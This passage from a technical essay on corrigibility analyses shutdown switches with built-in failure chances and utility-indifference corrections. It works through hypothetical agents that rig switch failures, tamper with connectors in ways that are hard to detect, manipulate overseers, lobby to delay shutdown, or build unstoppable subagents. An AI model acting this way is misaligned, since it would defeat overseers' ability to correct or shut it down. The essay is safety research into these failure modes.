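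The agent then reasons that if it could prove that crossing leads to −10, it would prefer to stay, so it would cross only because of the rule. The troll would then blow up the bridge, and crossing would indeed lead to −10. So if the claim is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that whenever a suitable formal system can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true", it can prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to −10, and it stays. It would stay even if it lost only 0.000001 in an explosion. According to *Troll Bridge*, one type of agent that learns about logic over time might cross safely for a long time before it finds the proof and stops crossing.

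With a switch, the operators can unintentionally end up in the troll's role. An agent that learns from failed presses has only seen failures that people then reacted to. However many failures it sees, it will learn a value of 7 and have no evidence that an ignored press could be worth 10.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is an unfair test, because randomized experiments are one of the best ways to learn about cause and effect, and a troll that targets them can defeat almost any method of exploring. This is a good reply if the question is which learning method is best. It is less useful to the designer of a switch, because people's reactions to a failed press are a normal part of the agent's environment. The designer can train the operators, though, which is not possible with the troll.

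Hudson's method is exposed to the same problem, because it relies on refusals costing the agent nothing. Hudson remarks that people will probably cooperate more with an agent known to accept updates, but for the same reason they may be more alarmed if it refuses one. In the earlier example, the target was worth 10, the detour to disable the shutdown tile left the agent with 9, and the tile sent a request 90% of the time. Suppose that people react to a refusal in a way that costs the agent 3. Going straight to the target and refusing is then worth

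0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3.

With the bonus of 0.1, the agent disables the tile before accepting, because this gets it 9.1, while going straight and accepting gets it 7.4. Any reaction that reduces its reward by more than about 1.1 is enough to bring back this behavior. People would therefore have to treat a forced refusal as routine during training.

Experiments can also mislead an agent when nobody notices them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that gets a small reward for choosing 10 over 5, and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to choose 5. Suppose the larger reward is 100 times the predicted probability of choosing 5. Always choosing 5 would earn 105. But the predictor can't foresee individual experiments, so whenever the agent tries 10 instead of 5, it gets 5 more and the prediction stays the same. The agent learns to choose 10 nearly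 every time, the predictor comes to expect this, and the agent ends up with about 10.

A hidden switch failure has a similar limitation. It shows what happens when people expect the button to work, but can't show what they would do if they knew it never worked. This is the right case for the compensation term, because people normally expect the button to work.

The agent may also treat the failure branch as special. An exact maximizer of u would pursue u whatever it thought had caused the failure. A trained model might not, particularly if the designer staged failures to measure what u was worth. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that language models often say they think they are being tested. Their experiments suggest that what a model thinks a test is for matters more than being told that it is a test. A model that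 took a staged failure for a test of obedience might stop working, and the designer would then underestimate the value of u. Failures in ordinary use are a better source of data, and a switch that fails 1% of the time supplies about 100 of them in 10,000 presses.

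## Keeping the agent from influencing the failure

The compensation term depends on the average value of u over the presses that fail. If an agent can influence which presses fail, it can raise this average without doing any better at u, by making the switch fail when u happens to be high. The examples so far avoid this problem by assuming that failures are independent of everything else.

### Improbability drives

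Suppose an agent holds a lottery ticket that has a 0.1 chance of winning and is worth 1 if it wins. The agent maximizes its expected utility given that nobody presses its button. If it leaves the button alone, the ticket is worth 0.1. But it can build a device that presses the button whenever the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so given no press the ticket is worth 1, even though its real chance of winning is still 0.1.

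Benja Fallenstein, one of Soares's coauthors, described this case in 2014 and called it the "infinite improbability drive", a name Fallenstein credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. The agent acts as if it could make any event happen, however unlikely, as long as something presses the button whenever the event doesn't happen.

The arm that pressed a button after a coin landed tails was a small example of this drive. Soares and colleagues warn that the same motive could be disastrous in an agent that can't reach its own button. It might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button for it. If people tended to shut it down after what it saw as very good news, it would have a reason to change that tendency. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an online post that includes an account by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,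 describes an agent that terrifies its user after each setback so that button presses coincide with setbacks.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever act would be the best news about the world. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Giving each objective a fixed weight doesn't solve the problem. In Arbital's example, an agent adds 0.75 times the value of u given no press to 0.25 times the value of v given a press. Because the weights never change, the agent no longer gains by making a press more or less likely. But it can still choose which outcomes a press is correlated with. Suppose a winning lottery ticket is worth 1 under both objectives, and something presses the button whenever the ticket loses. The ticket then always wins when there is no press, so the total is 0.75 ×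 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. In another Arbital example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. By committing to press the button if the asteroid hits, the agent acts as though it had cut that chance to 25%.

Another rule would require the weight on v to match the real chance of a press. Arbital works through this rule as a simplified version of a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. If the agent starts with a weight of 10%, planning to press only if the asteroid hits seems to reduce the chance of impact to 10%. But the asteroid is still 99% likely to hit, so the real chance of a press under this plan is 99%. With a weight of 99%, the agent prefers to press only if the asteroid misses, which seems to reduce the chance of impact to 1%. The real chance of a press is then 1%, which makes the first plan look better again, so the agent never settles on either plan.

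### A drive inside the failing switch

The compensation term in *Indifference utility functions* is also conditional on people pressing the button and the objective not changing. The same ticket is worth 1 under u if it wins. If failures are independent of the lottery, 10% of failed presses coincide with a winning ticket, so E(u | Press, failure) is 0.1.

Now suppose the agent adds a failure chance of 100ε in winning cases only, perhaps by loosening a connector. The switch fails with probability ε if the ticket loses and 101ε if it wins, so

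E(u | Press, failure) = (0.1 × 101ε) / (0.1 × 101ε + 0.9 × ε) = 10.1/11 ≈ 0.92.

The compensation makes a successful switch worth 0.92 as well. If nobody presses the button, the ticket is still worth only 0.1, so the agent now has a strong reason to make people press it, even though the compensation was supposed to remove any such reason.

At ε = 0.000001, the extra 100ε chance of failure is only one in ten thousand. The next table holds the agent's influence at that level and varies ε.

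| ε | Extra failure chance when the ticket wins | Value of a press to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.101 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.109 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.18 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.55 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.92 |

A smaller ε is easier to manipulate because the same influence from the agent is larger relative to ε. When ε is one in a hundred, the loose connector hardly changes the mix of failures, but when ε is one in a million, the agent causes most of them. The designer therefore has a reason to keep ε well above the smallest value at which the agent still plans properly, even though more presses would then fail.

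The tampering would be hard to notice because it raises the overall failure rate only from 1 in a million to 11 in a million. Over 100,000 presses, an untouched switch has about a 10% chance of failing at least once, and the tampered one has about a 67% chance.

The agent can also get the same result by making the switch more reliable. If it reduces the failure chance to ε/100 when the ticket loses and does nothing when it wins, the value of a failed press is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009), which is again about 0.92. To the operator, this would look like maintenance. Or the agent could leave the overall rate unchanged, with a failure chance of 10ε when the ticket wins and zero when it loses. Failures would still happen once in a million presses, so a designer who only counted them would find nothing wrong. But every failure would now come with a winning ticket, so a failed press would be worth 1.

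Fallenstein couldn't see how to build a drive if the failure was independent of everything else and out of the agent's control, but wasn't sure that one could prove it impossible. For luck that neither the agent nor the failure can change, there is a short proof. When the agent plans, it gives failed presses the whole probability of a press. If failures are independent of the ticket, wins are as common among failed presses as among all presses. The agent therefore acts as if the probability of winning were

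P(no press) × P(win | no press) + P(Press) × P(win | Press),

which is just P(win), or 0.1. The agent can build any device it likes to link presses to the ticket, and the sum won't change. (It will still make bad bets on the failure itself, since independence doesn't correct its view of how often presses fail.)

### Basing the compensation on the history

One remedy is to calculate the compensation separately for each history up to the press, instead of using a single average over all failed presses. Armstrong's 2010 construction sorted possible worlds by these histories, and Armstrong and O'Rourke make their corrective reward depend on everything the agent has observed and done by the time its reward changes. They prove that the agent acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new one afterwards. In their theorem the change happens at a set time, so the agent cannot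 influence whether it happens.

Suppose the agent has already seen the result of the lottery when people press the button. In every failure with that history, u is worth 1 if the ticket won and 0 if it lost, however often failures happen. Before the draw, the agent therefore expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and loosening the connector gains it nothing.

A reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* suggested a similar scheme and thought it fully solved the narrow problem of swapping objectives. In the example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When the button is pressed, a device works out how far he is from each place. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, it adds £10 to his pay. Bob can't recover money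 he lost to a delay by having the button pressed, because the device measures from where he is at that moment.

This works only for luck whose result is already known. Suppose there is an even chance that a crowd is blocking the way to the bridge, which would cost Bob 20 minutes, and neither he nor the device knows whether the crowd is there. The device allows for the average delay of 10 minutes. Bob can set up a sensor that presses the button if it detects the crowd. He is then paid as if he had lost 10 minutes, when staying on course would have cost him 20, so he gains £10 whenever there is a crowd. Similarly, if the lottery result is in a sealed envelope, the agent's history is the same whether it has won or lost. A scanner that reads the envelope and loosens the connector if the agent has won raises the value of a failed press back to 0.92.

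Calculating the payment afterwards would help. The reader mentions an actuary who pays Bob once everything that happened is known. That actuary would charge him for the full 20 minutes. For the switch, the compensation would depend on what the envelope really contained rather than on what the agent had seen.

Even then, a history that ends at the press leaves out what happens afterwards. The agent might arrange for somebody to give it a thousand tickets if the switch fails. This would raise E(u | Press, failure), and therefore the compensation for every successful switch, even though the agent would almost never receive the tickets. Armstrong and O'Rourke's own correction avoids this because it uses the most the agent could expect under the old reward given that history, without assuming a failure. But somebody, or the agent itself, then has to calculate that figure without any real failures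 to check it against.

### Putting the failure out of reach

The designer could instead try to guarantee independence physically. A sealed box inside the switch could block or pass each signal depending on the result of a quantum measurement of the kind Armstrong advised. The box should make the measurement only after the press, so that the agent can't learn the result in advance.

The box has to be very well sealed. To keep the value of a failed press below 0.11 in the lottery example, the designer must ensure that the agent can add at most about ε/9 to the chance of failure when the ticket wins. At ε = 0.000001, that is one in nine million. No practical number of test presses could confirm a limit that small, so the designer would have to rely on knowing how the box works.

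Optimizers also find physical connections that nobody anticipated. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the solutions turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Similarly, although a quantum source may be unpredictable, an agent might be able to influence the ordinary electronics that read and transmit its result.

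The agent can also keep its objective from changing without touching the box if it can cut the wire behind it. *Indifference utility functions* counts a press as a failure whenever the objective stays the same afterward, even if the agent cut the wire. The designer can prevent this by counting a press as a failure only when the box blocks it, but must use that definition throughout the formula.

Suppose it applies only to the compensation term, and v is always worth 0. The box blocks signals without regard to the lottery, so C is 0.1. An agent that cuts the wire whenever its ticket wins keeps u in those cases and gets 1. When the ticket loses, it lets the switch work and gets 0.1. On average, it gets

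0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

This is much less than 0.92, and the agent has to cut the wire after every win to get it, but it is still more than 0.1. If the indicators in the formula also refer to the box, cutting the wire no longer helps. Once the box has let a signal through, the agent's utility is v + C whether or not the signal arrives, so a press is worth 0.1 again.

### Events that the agent can't rig

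Armstrong and O'Rourke formalize what the box is supposed to do. A policy is a rule for how the agent acts after each possible history. They call an event unriggable if, after any history, its probability is the same under every policy the agent could follow.

This condition alone doesn't rule out a drive. In the earlier example, the agent made the switch fail with probability 10ε if its ticket won and never if it lost. If the result stays hidden in an envelope until the end, the probability of failure is ε at every point where the agent makes a decision, whether or not it tampers. The failure is therefore unriggable, even though it happens only when the ticket wins.

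The causal counterfactual, Armstrong and O'Rourke's method for letting people control an agent through an event it can influence, therefore requires more. Let X be that event, such as a press. The designer wants the agent to pursue a reward R₁ if X happens and R₀ if it doesn't. Instead of using X directly, the designer finds two unriggable events, Y₁ to stand in for X and Y₀ to stand in for its absence. They must meet four conditions:

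1. After any history, Y₁ is no more likely than X would be if the agent did its utmost to prevent X. Similarly, Y₀ is no more likely than the absence of X would be if the agent did its utmost to cause X.
2. Y₁ is statistically independent of R₁, and Y₀ of R₀.
3. After every history, at least one of Y₁ and Y₀ has a positive probability.
4. The agent's reward is R₁ if Y₁ happens, plus R₀ if Y₀ happens, and nothing otherwise.

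The first condition gives people control. Once X is certain, Y₀ is impossible, so the agent can earn a reward only through R₁. The second allows the agent's expected reward to be written as

P(Y₁) × E(R₁) + P(Y₀) × E(R₀).

The agent can't change either probability, and it can't raise the value of a reward only in the cases where that reward counts. It can only try to increase R₁ and R₀ themselves. Without the third condition, both events could be impossible after some history. The agent would then get no reward whatever it did, and its behavior would be as arbitrary as if its compensation term were undefined. Taylor's three-sided die has the same structure, with the two rare rolls as Y₁ and Y₀.

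For example, the concert robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for each mistake that people find and correct when they check 1% of customers.

If the robot gives wristbands only to customers who look old enough, it gets a third of customers wrong, and people catch it in a mistake with probability 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300 per customer. Half of customers end up with a wristband and buy a drink, so the robot earns 1/2 − 1/300, or 149/300, per customer. If it gives everybody a wristband, it is wrong about the half who are too young. People catch 1/200 of all customers and take their wristbands, and the other 199/200 buy drinks. The robot then earns 199/200 − 1/200, or 99/100, per customer.

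The remedy, counting drinks only for checked customers, is a causal counterfactual. Its two stand-in events are people checking the customer and finding them old enough, and people checking and finding them too young.

| Who gets a wristband | Average penalty | Drinks if all of them count | Total | Drinks if only checked customers count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who look old enough | −1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 | 1/200 | 1/600 |
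| Everybody | −1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 | 1/200 | 0 |

Among the customers people check, every adult ends up with a wristband and every minor ends up without one, regardless of what the robot did. The robot therefore earns 1/200 from drinks under both policies. The policies differ only in their penalties, which favor giving wristbands to customers who look old enough.

The robot still has a reason to serve the other 99% properly, because it usually can't tell whether people have checked a customer. Of 300 customers who look old enough and get a wristband from the robot, about 200 are adults and 100 are minors. People check two of the adults and one of the minors, and remove the minor's wristband. When one of the remaining 299 reaches the bar, there is a 2/299 chance that serving a drink will earn the robot 1, and no chance that it will lose 1. If the staff stamped the hand of everyone they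 checked, the robot would gain nothing by serving a customer without a stamp, and the third condition would fail.

With the fix, the better policy scores only 1/600 more per customer, so a robot whose plans can fall short of the best by 0.002 per customer might still give everybody a wristband. The checks also have to stay random. If the robot could steer all of them towards adults, the events would no longer be unriggable, and it would double its earnings from drinks to 1/100.

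### Keeping the odds from before the agent acted

Armstrong has also proposed stratified indifference, which doesn't use a rare failure. It compares each action with a default action and scores the results using the odds of people choosing u or v under the default. Armstrong wanted the agent to be indifferent between those two choices, instead of between a switch that works and one that fails, because people react so strangely to a failure. But the obvious ways of making the agent indifferent to people's choice let it build a drive.

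In his example, people will later choose u or v with equal probability, and the agent can influence their choice. The agent has a lottery ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the agent can invest the money to raise the value of whichever objective people choose to 1. Otherwise u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. The agent could arrange for people to choose u if and only if the ticket wins, so the value of u given that people choose it would be 1. An agent whose compensation made v worth as much as u would then expect 1, and one that gave each objective a fixed weight of one half would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Both are more than the agent could expect without influencing the choice.

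Stratified indifference groups the possible outcomes by the values u and v would have under the default action. For each group, it weights u by the probability that people would have chosen it under that action, and keeps that weight even if the agent acts differently.

| Outcome under the default | Probability | Weight on u | Default values of u and v | Default score | Values after the manipulation | Score after the manipulation |
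|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket loses | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.225 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Ticket wins, people choose u | 0.05 | 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Ticket wins, people choose v | 0.05 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.05 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Total | | | | 0.325 | | 0.3 |

The manipulation changes only the last group, where people would have chosen v. Only v counts there, and it falls from 1 to 0.5 because the agent now invests its winnings in u, so the agent does better by not manipulating people.

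The method also distinguishes this manipulation from a real improvement with the same final result. Suppose that, with no lottery, u is worth 0.1 by default and v is worth 0.55. An action raises u to 1, lowers v to 0.5 and, separately, reduces the chance that people choose u to 0.1. As in the manipulated lottery, people choose u, worth 1, 10% of the time and v, worth 0.5, the rest of the time. But here the score rises from 0.325 to 0.75, so the agent takes the action, because the score counts the real increase in u and ignores the lower chance that people choose it.

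Armstrong originally planned to split the groups further, by whether people would have chosen u or v, but decided this seemed unnecessary. The further split does matter in some cases. Suppose u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5 in two equally likely situations, and people choose u in the first and v in the second. Both situations have the same values, so they belong to one group with a weight of 0.5 on u. The agent then finds a way to raise u to 1, but only in the second situation, where people choose v. This helps nobody, but it raises the group's average score from 0.25 to 0.5. If the two situations were in separate groups, the agent would get no credit for the change.

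The method also requires a detailed model of the world, because for each way the default could turn out, the agent has to know what its other actions would have led to if chance events had gone the same way. Like Armstrong and O'Rourke's method based on a default policy, it requires someone to choose a sensible default.

### Why players can't do this with trembles

Game theorists don't need to keep players from influencing trembles, because the analyst writes the chance of a tremble, and the odds of each move during one, into the rules of the perturbed game. The players take these numbers as given. (Van Damme and Weibull do let players choose how carefully to act, but more care reduces their payoff.) A tremble is also equally likely at every point in an information set, so a player who doesn't know whether a ticket has won can't tremble more often when it has.

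Even a player who could tamper with trembles would gain very little. Players maximize their average payoff over the whole game, where a lapse counts only in proportion to its real probability. Suppose a player could add 0.0001 to the chance of a lapse when a ticket wins, with 1 at stake. The ticket wins one time in ten, so the player's expected payoff would change by at most 0.00001. By contrast, at ε = 0.000001, the same influence over whether the switch fails raises the value of a press by about 0.82, because the compensation is calculated from the rare failures but added after every successful switch.

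## What the failure chance leaves undecided

A built-in failure chance determines what u is worth when the switch fails, a value the agent needs but lacks when the switch is perfect. It still gives the agent no reason to keep the switch working. Keeping it working and letting it fail have the same expected utility, so an agent that maximizes expected utility may choose either.

Suppose the agent is about to build a helper program for its work. One version of the helper shuts down whenever the agent does, and the other never stops. They cost the same and work equally well. As before, u is worth 10 after a failed press, and with the obedient helper v is worth 4 after a successful switch. With the unstoppable helper, v is worth −96, because half the system keeps running after a shutdown. The compensation term in *Indifference utility functions* is therefore 10 − 4 = 6 with the obedient helper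 and 10 + 96 = 106 with the unstoppable one. A press is worth

ε × 10 + (1 − ε) × (4 + 6) = 10

with the obedient helper and

ε × 10 + (1 − ε) × (−96 + 106) = 10

with the unstoppable one. Whatever the agent loses under v after a successful switch, C rises by the same amount. Raising ε from one in a million to one half makes the loss rarer, but the agent was already getting all of it back, so neither total changes.

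The agent has no objection to breaking its own switch either. If it cuts the wire, every press fails and is worth 10. (The success branch then has probability zero, so C is undefined again, but this time no possible outcome depends on it.)

### When the tie breaks the wrong way

The two helpers are tied only because they are equally good under u. Soares and colleagues prove for their own version of the correction that if one action is better under u by any amount, the agent takes it, however much worse it is under v. If the unstoppable helper were 0.001 better under u, the agent would build it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives another way this could happen. The agent might find a slightly better use for the hardware or computing power that the shutdown button takes up.

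Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between two of their five requirements, that the agent build only successors that obey shutdown commands and that it otherwise maximize u. If an agent behaves exactly like a u maximizer until the press, it has to take the extra 0.001. The researchers ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behavior, and they reject "at all costs" because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

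Armstrong was more hopeful in 2010. He thought an agent that redesigned itself would keep its indifference unless it had some special reason not to, such as another agent threatening to blow up indifferent AIs. But he added that this was not guaranteed, and that the agent might defeat the purpose of indifference in other ways.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button, and loses 2 for each one after that. It earns 1 for each electric car throughout. In one test, the agent could press the button, disable it, or leave it alone. When pressing or disabling it lowered that step's output by 1%, the agent left it alone. When neither action changed the output, all three options were equally good. When either action raised the output by 1%, the agent preferred both to leaving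 the button alone and was indifferent between them.

### Which losses the agent gets back

Holtman attributes part of the negative result in Soares and colleagues to their model, in which nothing can alter the agent's objective. In the factory simulation, the objective is part of the world, so the agent can rewrite it. The agent avoids any rewrite that would change what it builds after the button is pressed, such as one that gave it more reward for petrol cars than for electric ones.

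The reason seems to be that the simulated agent's correction subtracts what a proper v maximizer could achieve from that point on, whether or not the agent achieves it. Suppose shutting down scores 4 under v and carrying on scores 1. If the agent rewrites itself so that it will carry on after a press, a v maximizer in its place could still get 4, so the correction stays at 6. The agent then gets 1 + 6 = 7 instead of 4 + 6 = 10, which gives it a reason to leave its objective alone.

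This protection doesn't extend to equipment. If the agent wrecks the machinery it needs for a safe shutdown, even a perfect v maximizer could get only 1. The correction then rises to 9, which brings the total back to 10. In another of Holtman's simulations, an outside process was going to disable electric car production at step 10. The agent could have prevented this at step 3 by building one car fewer, but it didn't. After the press, it built electric cars for three steps and then built nothing.

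### What else indifference fails to secure

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define shutdown instructability, a standard with three conditions. The agent must be obedient, meaning that it and any subagents shut down on request. It must ensure that its overseer is vigilant, meaning that she requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would be better off with one. And it must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down wouldn't leave her with negative expected utility, where zero is a neutral level. This last condition stops an agent from making itself indispensable. They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions never leaves the overseer with negative expected utility.

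For an indifferent agent, they prove only a weaker result, in which it obeys requests that have some chance of arising under its own plan. Even this takes four assumptions:

1. Whatever the agent does in pursuit of its ordinary objective leaves the overseer vigilant.
2. Its earlier actions always leave it able to obey, which rules out unstoppable subagents.
3. Every request has a positive probability, whatever the agent does.
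4. Shutting down never leaves the overseer with negative expected utility.

A built-in failure chance provides none of these. The third concerns what the overseer asks for, although it sounds similar to a failure chance. If the agent locks the door to the room with the button, the probability of a press is zero whatever the value of ε.

The counterexample concerns the first assumption. The overseer is equally likely to want the agent running or shut down, and she asks for what she wants unless the agent manipulates her. Manipulating her adds a little to the agent's task reward, and it sometimes stops her from requesting a shutdown she wants. The indifferent agent manipulates her and then does exactly what she asks. Her average utility is −1/4, less than a shutdown would have given her. The agent gains nothing from the change in her request, which is a side effect of doing its task.

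Carey and Everitt also analyze an approach by Jessica Taylor, which they call causal indifference. It scores a plan once as though people had told the agent to continue and once as though they had told it to stop, then adds the two scores. The earlier agent could give up 0.1 of u to raise v from 4 to 9. Under this approach, its total is 10 + 4 = 14 without the preparation and 9.9 + 9 = 18.9 with it, so it prepares. Such an agent also avoids building unstoppable subagents, but it still manipulates the overseer in the counterexample.

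### Leaving the agent a share of the new objective

The obvious way to break a tie is to change the payoffs slightly. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest this for their corrective reward, which raises the agent's new reward to the most it could have expected under the old one. They call the arrangement unstable because the agent could delete the corrective reward without gaining or losing any expected reward. If the old reward is worth 10 and the new one 4, for example, the corrective reward adds 6, so the agent expects 10 whether it accepts the change or removes the whole mechanism and keeps its old reward.

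They suggest multiplying the subtracted term by slightly less than 1, which leaves the agent a small share of its new reward. With a share of 1%, as in the earlier example, the agent expects 10.04 from the change, so it has a reason to keep the mechanism. They think the agent would probably still act as intended before and after the change, but they don't prove it.

That 1% would also give the agent a reason to do some upkeep. The unstoppable helper lowers v by 100, so the agent would give up as much as 1 unit of u to build the obedient one if it were certain of a press, or 0.2 if the chance of a press were 20%. If a button triggers the change, the extra 0.04 also gives the agent a reason to cause a press, and it would give up as much as 0.04 to cause one that wasn't otherwise going to happen.

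Holtman tried multiplying the whole correction by 0.9. With the same values, a press is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4, which is less than 10, so the agent has a reason to avoid a press. The factory agent chose a second assembly line it could stop rather than one it couldn't, but it also spent two steps lobbying people to delay the press.

### How large a bonus has to be

A designer could instead give the agent a fixed bonus b each time people press the button and the switch works. The designer must add it on top of C, because making it part of v would raise the expected value of v by b and lower C by b, leaving the agent no better off.

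Suppose the agent can maintain its switch at a cost of 0.1 under u or neglect it. A maintained switch works 99% of the time, and a neglected one never works. People press the button with a probability of 20%. Neglect is worth 10, and maintenance is worth

10 − 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.99 × b.

The agent maintains the switch if b is more than 0.1/0.198, or about 0.51. If the agent can also guarantee a press by giving up a further 1 unit of utility, doing so raises the chance of a press by 0.8. Since the switch fails 1% of the time, the chance of collecting the bonus rises by 0.792, so the agent guarantees the press if b is more than 1/0.792, or about 1.26.

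| Bonus | Neglect the switch | Maintain it | Maintain it and cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 9.94 | 9.10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10.06 | 9.69 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.30 | 10.88 |

The agent behaves well only if the bonus is between 0.51 and 1.26. The failure chance, ε, hardly matters, because increasing it multiplies both limits by the same factor. At ε = 0.5, the limits are 1 and 2.5.

There may be no bonus that makes the agent maintain the switch without also causing a press. With these probabilities, such a bonus exists only if causing a press costs more than four times as much as maintaining the switch. If causing a press costs only 0.3, the agent neglects the switch when the bonus is below about 0.40, and maintains it and causes a press when the bonus is higher. A suitable bonus is harder to find when people rarely press the switch. If they press only 1% of the time, the bonus would have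 to exceed 10 to make maintenance alone worthwhile, but at about 1.11 the agent already prefers to maintain the switch and cause a press.

Hudson's bonus δ rewards neither presses nor upkeep of the update channel. The agent gets δ for choosing to accept updates, even if the channel is broken and none can arrive, so it gets 10 + δ if it neglects the channel and 9.9 + δ if it spends 0.1 on repairs. Hudson acknowledges that the method doesn't strictly discourage blocking updates in ways that leave the agent's utility unchanged, and advises building the channel so that disrupting it always lowers that utility.

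Hudson adds a separate penalty for creating successor agents that don't accept updates or don't pass this property on. The penalty is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest values an action can have under the original goal, so no gain can outweigh it. Applying the penalty requires a list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to later work, but suggests that "training a neural network on an incorrigible goal" could serve as an approximation for now.

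A designer could treat upkeep the same way and give the agent a bonus for a working switch whether or not anyone presses it. Any bonus above 0.1 would then be enough in the example, however rare presses are, and the agent would gain nothing extra by causing a press. Holtman does this with a penalty. The factory agent loses 10,000 whenever it is in a situation where it could score less than 5 under the post-press objective. With this penalty, it gives up one car to protect electric car production, and it builds the assembly line that it can stop. The penalty doesn't depend on when the press comes, so the agent has no reason to lobby.

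However, the penalty protects only what v measures. The factory's v counts finished cars, so the agent could still build an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines. A large penalty makes the agent harder to bribe. When Holtman's agent had no penalty for changing its objective, it agreed to delete its correction for six petrol cars. With a penalty of 10,000, it demanded 5,006. But such an agent might divert a lot of resources to protecting its objective from giant meteorites, and it would be easy to extort. Two petrol cars are worth 4 to it, so it would hand them over to anyone whose threat to change its objective had more than about a 0.04% chance of being real.

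Soares and colleagues distrust penalties in general, because an agent with an incentive to resist its programmers will look for ways around the penalties. This objection is weaker here. An indifferent agent's only reason not to maintain the switch is that maintenance takes resources, so a modest reward can outweigh that reason. The agent would still have a reason to cheat if passing the designer's test took fewer resources than maintaining the switch.

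Better engineering can reduce the need for a bonus. Holtman proposes that the agent keep its first objective only while it receives regular signed messages from a remote center, so that people press the button by stopping the messages. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key, both of which take a lot of resources. If the agent let the receiver decay, the messages would stop arriving and its objective would change, so neglect would no longer disable the button.

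### Disturbing moves and disturbing payoffs

Trembles disturb the moves in a game, not the payoffs. Two years before Selten published them, Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, disturbed the payoffs instead to explain equilibria in which players choose at random. In such an equilibrium, each player is indifferent between the options they choose from, so it is unclear why they would stick to the exact odds the equilibrium requires.

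Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of utility by maintaining its switch, and 4 if the operator inspects the switch and finds it neglected. The operator loses 1 by inspecting and gains 2 if she catches neglect. In equilibrium, she inspects 25% of the time, so the agent expects to lose 0.25 × 4 = 1 by neglecting the switch, the same as by maintaining it. The agent neglects the switch 50% of the time, which makes the operator indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

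Now suppose that each player's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, and only that player knows the figure. Almost every agent then has a strictly best choice, which is to maintain the switch if its cost is low and neglect it if its cost is high. The same is true of the operator's choice whether to inspect. She inspects 25.1% of the time, and the agent neglects the switch 47.5% of the time. If the costs vary only between 0.99 and 1.01, the figures are 25.0% and 49.8%. Neither player chooses at random any more, but their behavior approaches the original odds as the range of costs narrows. Harsanyi proved that equilibria with random choices can be approximated this way in all but exceptional games.

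A built-in switch failure disturbs a move, so it can't break the tie between two options that are both worth 10. Disturbing a payoff can break the tie, but a random disturbance may favor either option. If unknown details of the hardware make maintenance better or worse by 0.001 with equal probability, the agent neglects its switch half the time, and it would do so even if the difference were a thousand times smaller. In the inspection game, more neglect would lead to more inspections, which would discourage neglect, but a compensated agent that nobody inspects has no such check.

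The designer therefore has to choose the direction of the disturbance and make it larger than any error in the estimated losses of utility. If upkeep lowers the agent's utility by between 0.05 and 0.15, the agent might still neglect the switch when the bonus for a working switch is 0.1, but a bonus of 0.2 would always be enough.

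## Specifying the counterfactual without a real failure

A real failure leaves people with an AI that ignored them, so a designer would prefer a switch that always works and another way to find out what u would have been worth. Several methods replace the failure with a belief, an assumption or an edited model of the world. Most cause no accidents, but someone has to choose numbers that real failures could have supplied.

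### Beliefs about impossible events

Ordinary probability theory starts with how likely each event is and gets conditional probabilities by division, which is how 0/0 arises. A conditional probability system starts with the conditional probabilities instead. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces the idea to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. It has three rules for P(V | U), the probability of V given U:

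1. Every event is certain given itself, so P(U | U) = 1.
2. If two events can't both happen, the probability of one or the other given U is the sum of their probabilities given U.
3. If V is part of X and X is part of U, then P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U).

Let U be all presses of a perfect switch, X the presses that fail, and V the failures in which the wire lost the signal. Since failures never happen, the third rule becomes 0 = P(V | X) × 0. If the system covers failed presses, it must contain a value for P(V | X). Every value from 0 to 1 satisfies the equation, so the designer has to pick one.

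Lexicographic beliefs organize these choices. The agent has a list of ordinary probability distributions, starting with its main theory of the world, then its fallbacks. It compares actions by their expected utility under the main theory and uses the next distribution only to break a tie. In Halpern's example, the main theory gives two outcomes equal chances, and the fallback gives the first outcome probability 1. The agent prefers a bet that pays 1 on the first outcome to one that pays 1 on the second, but raising the second payment by any amount reverses this preference.

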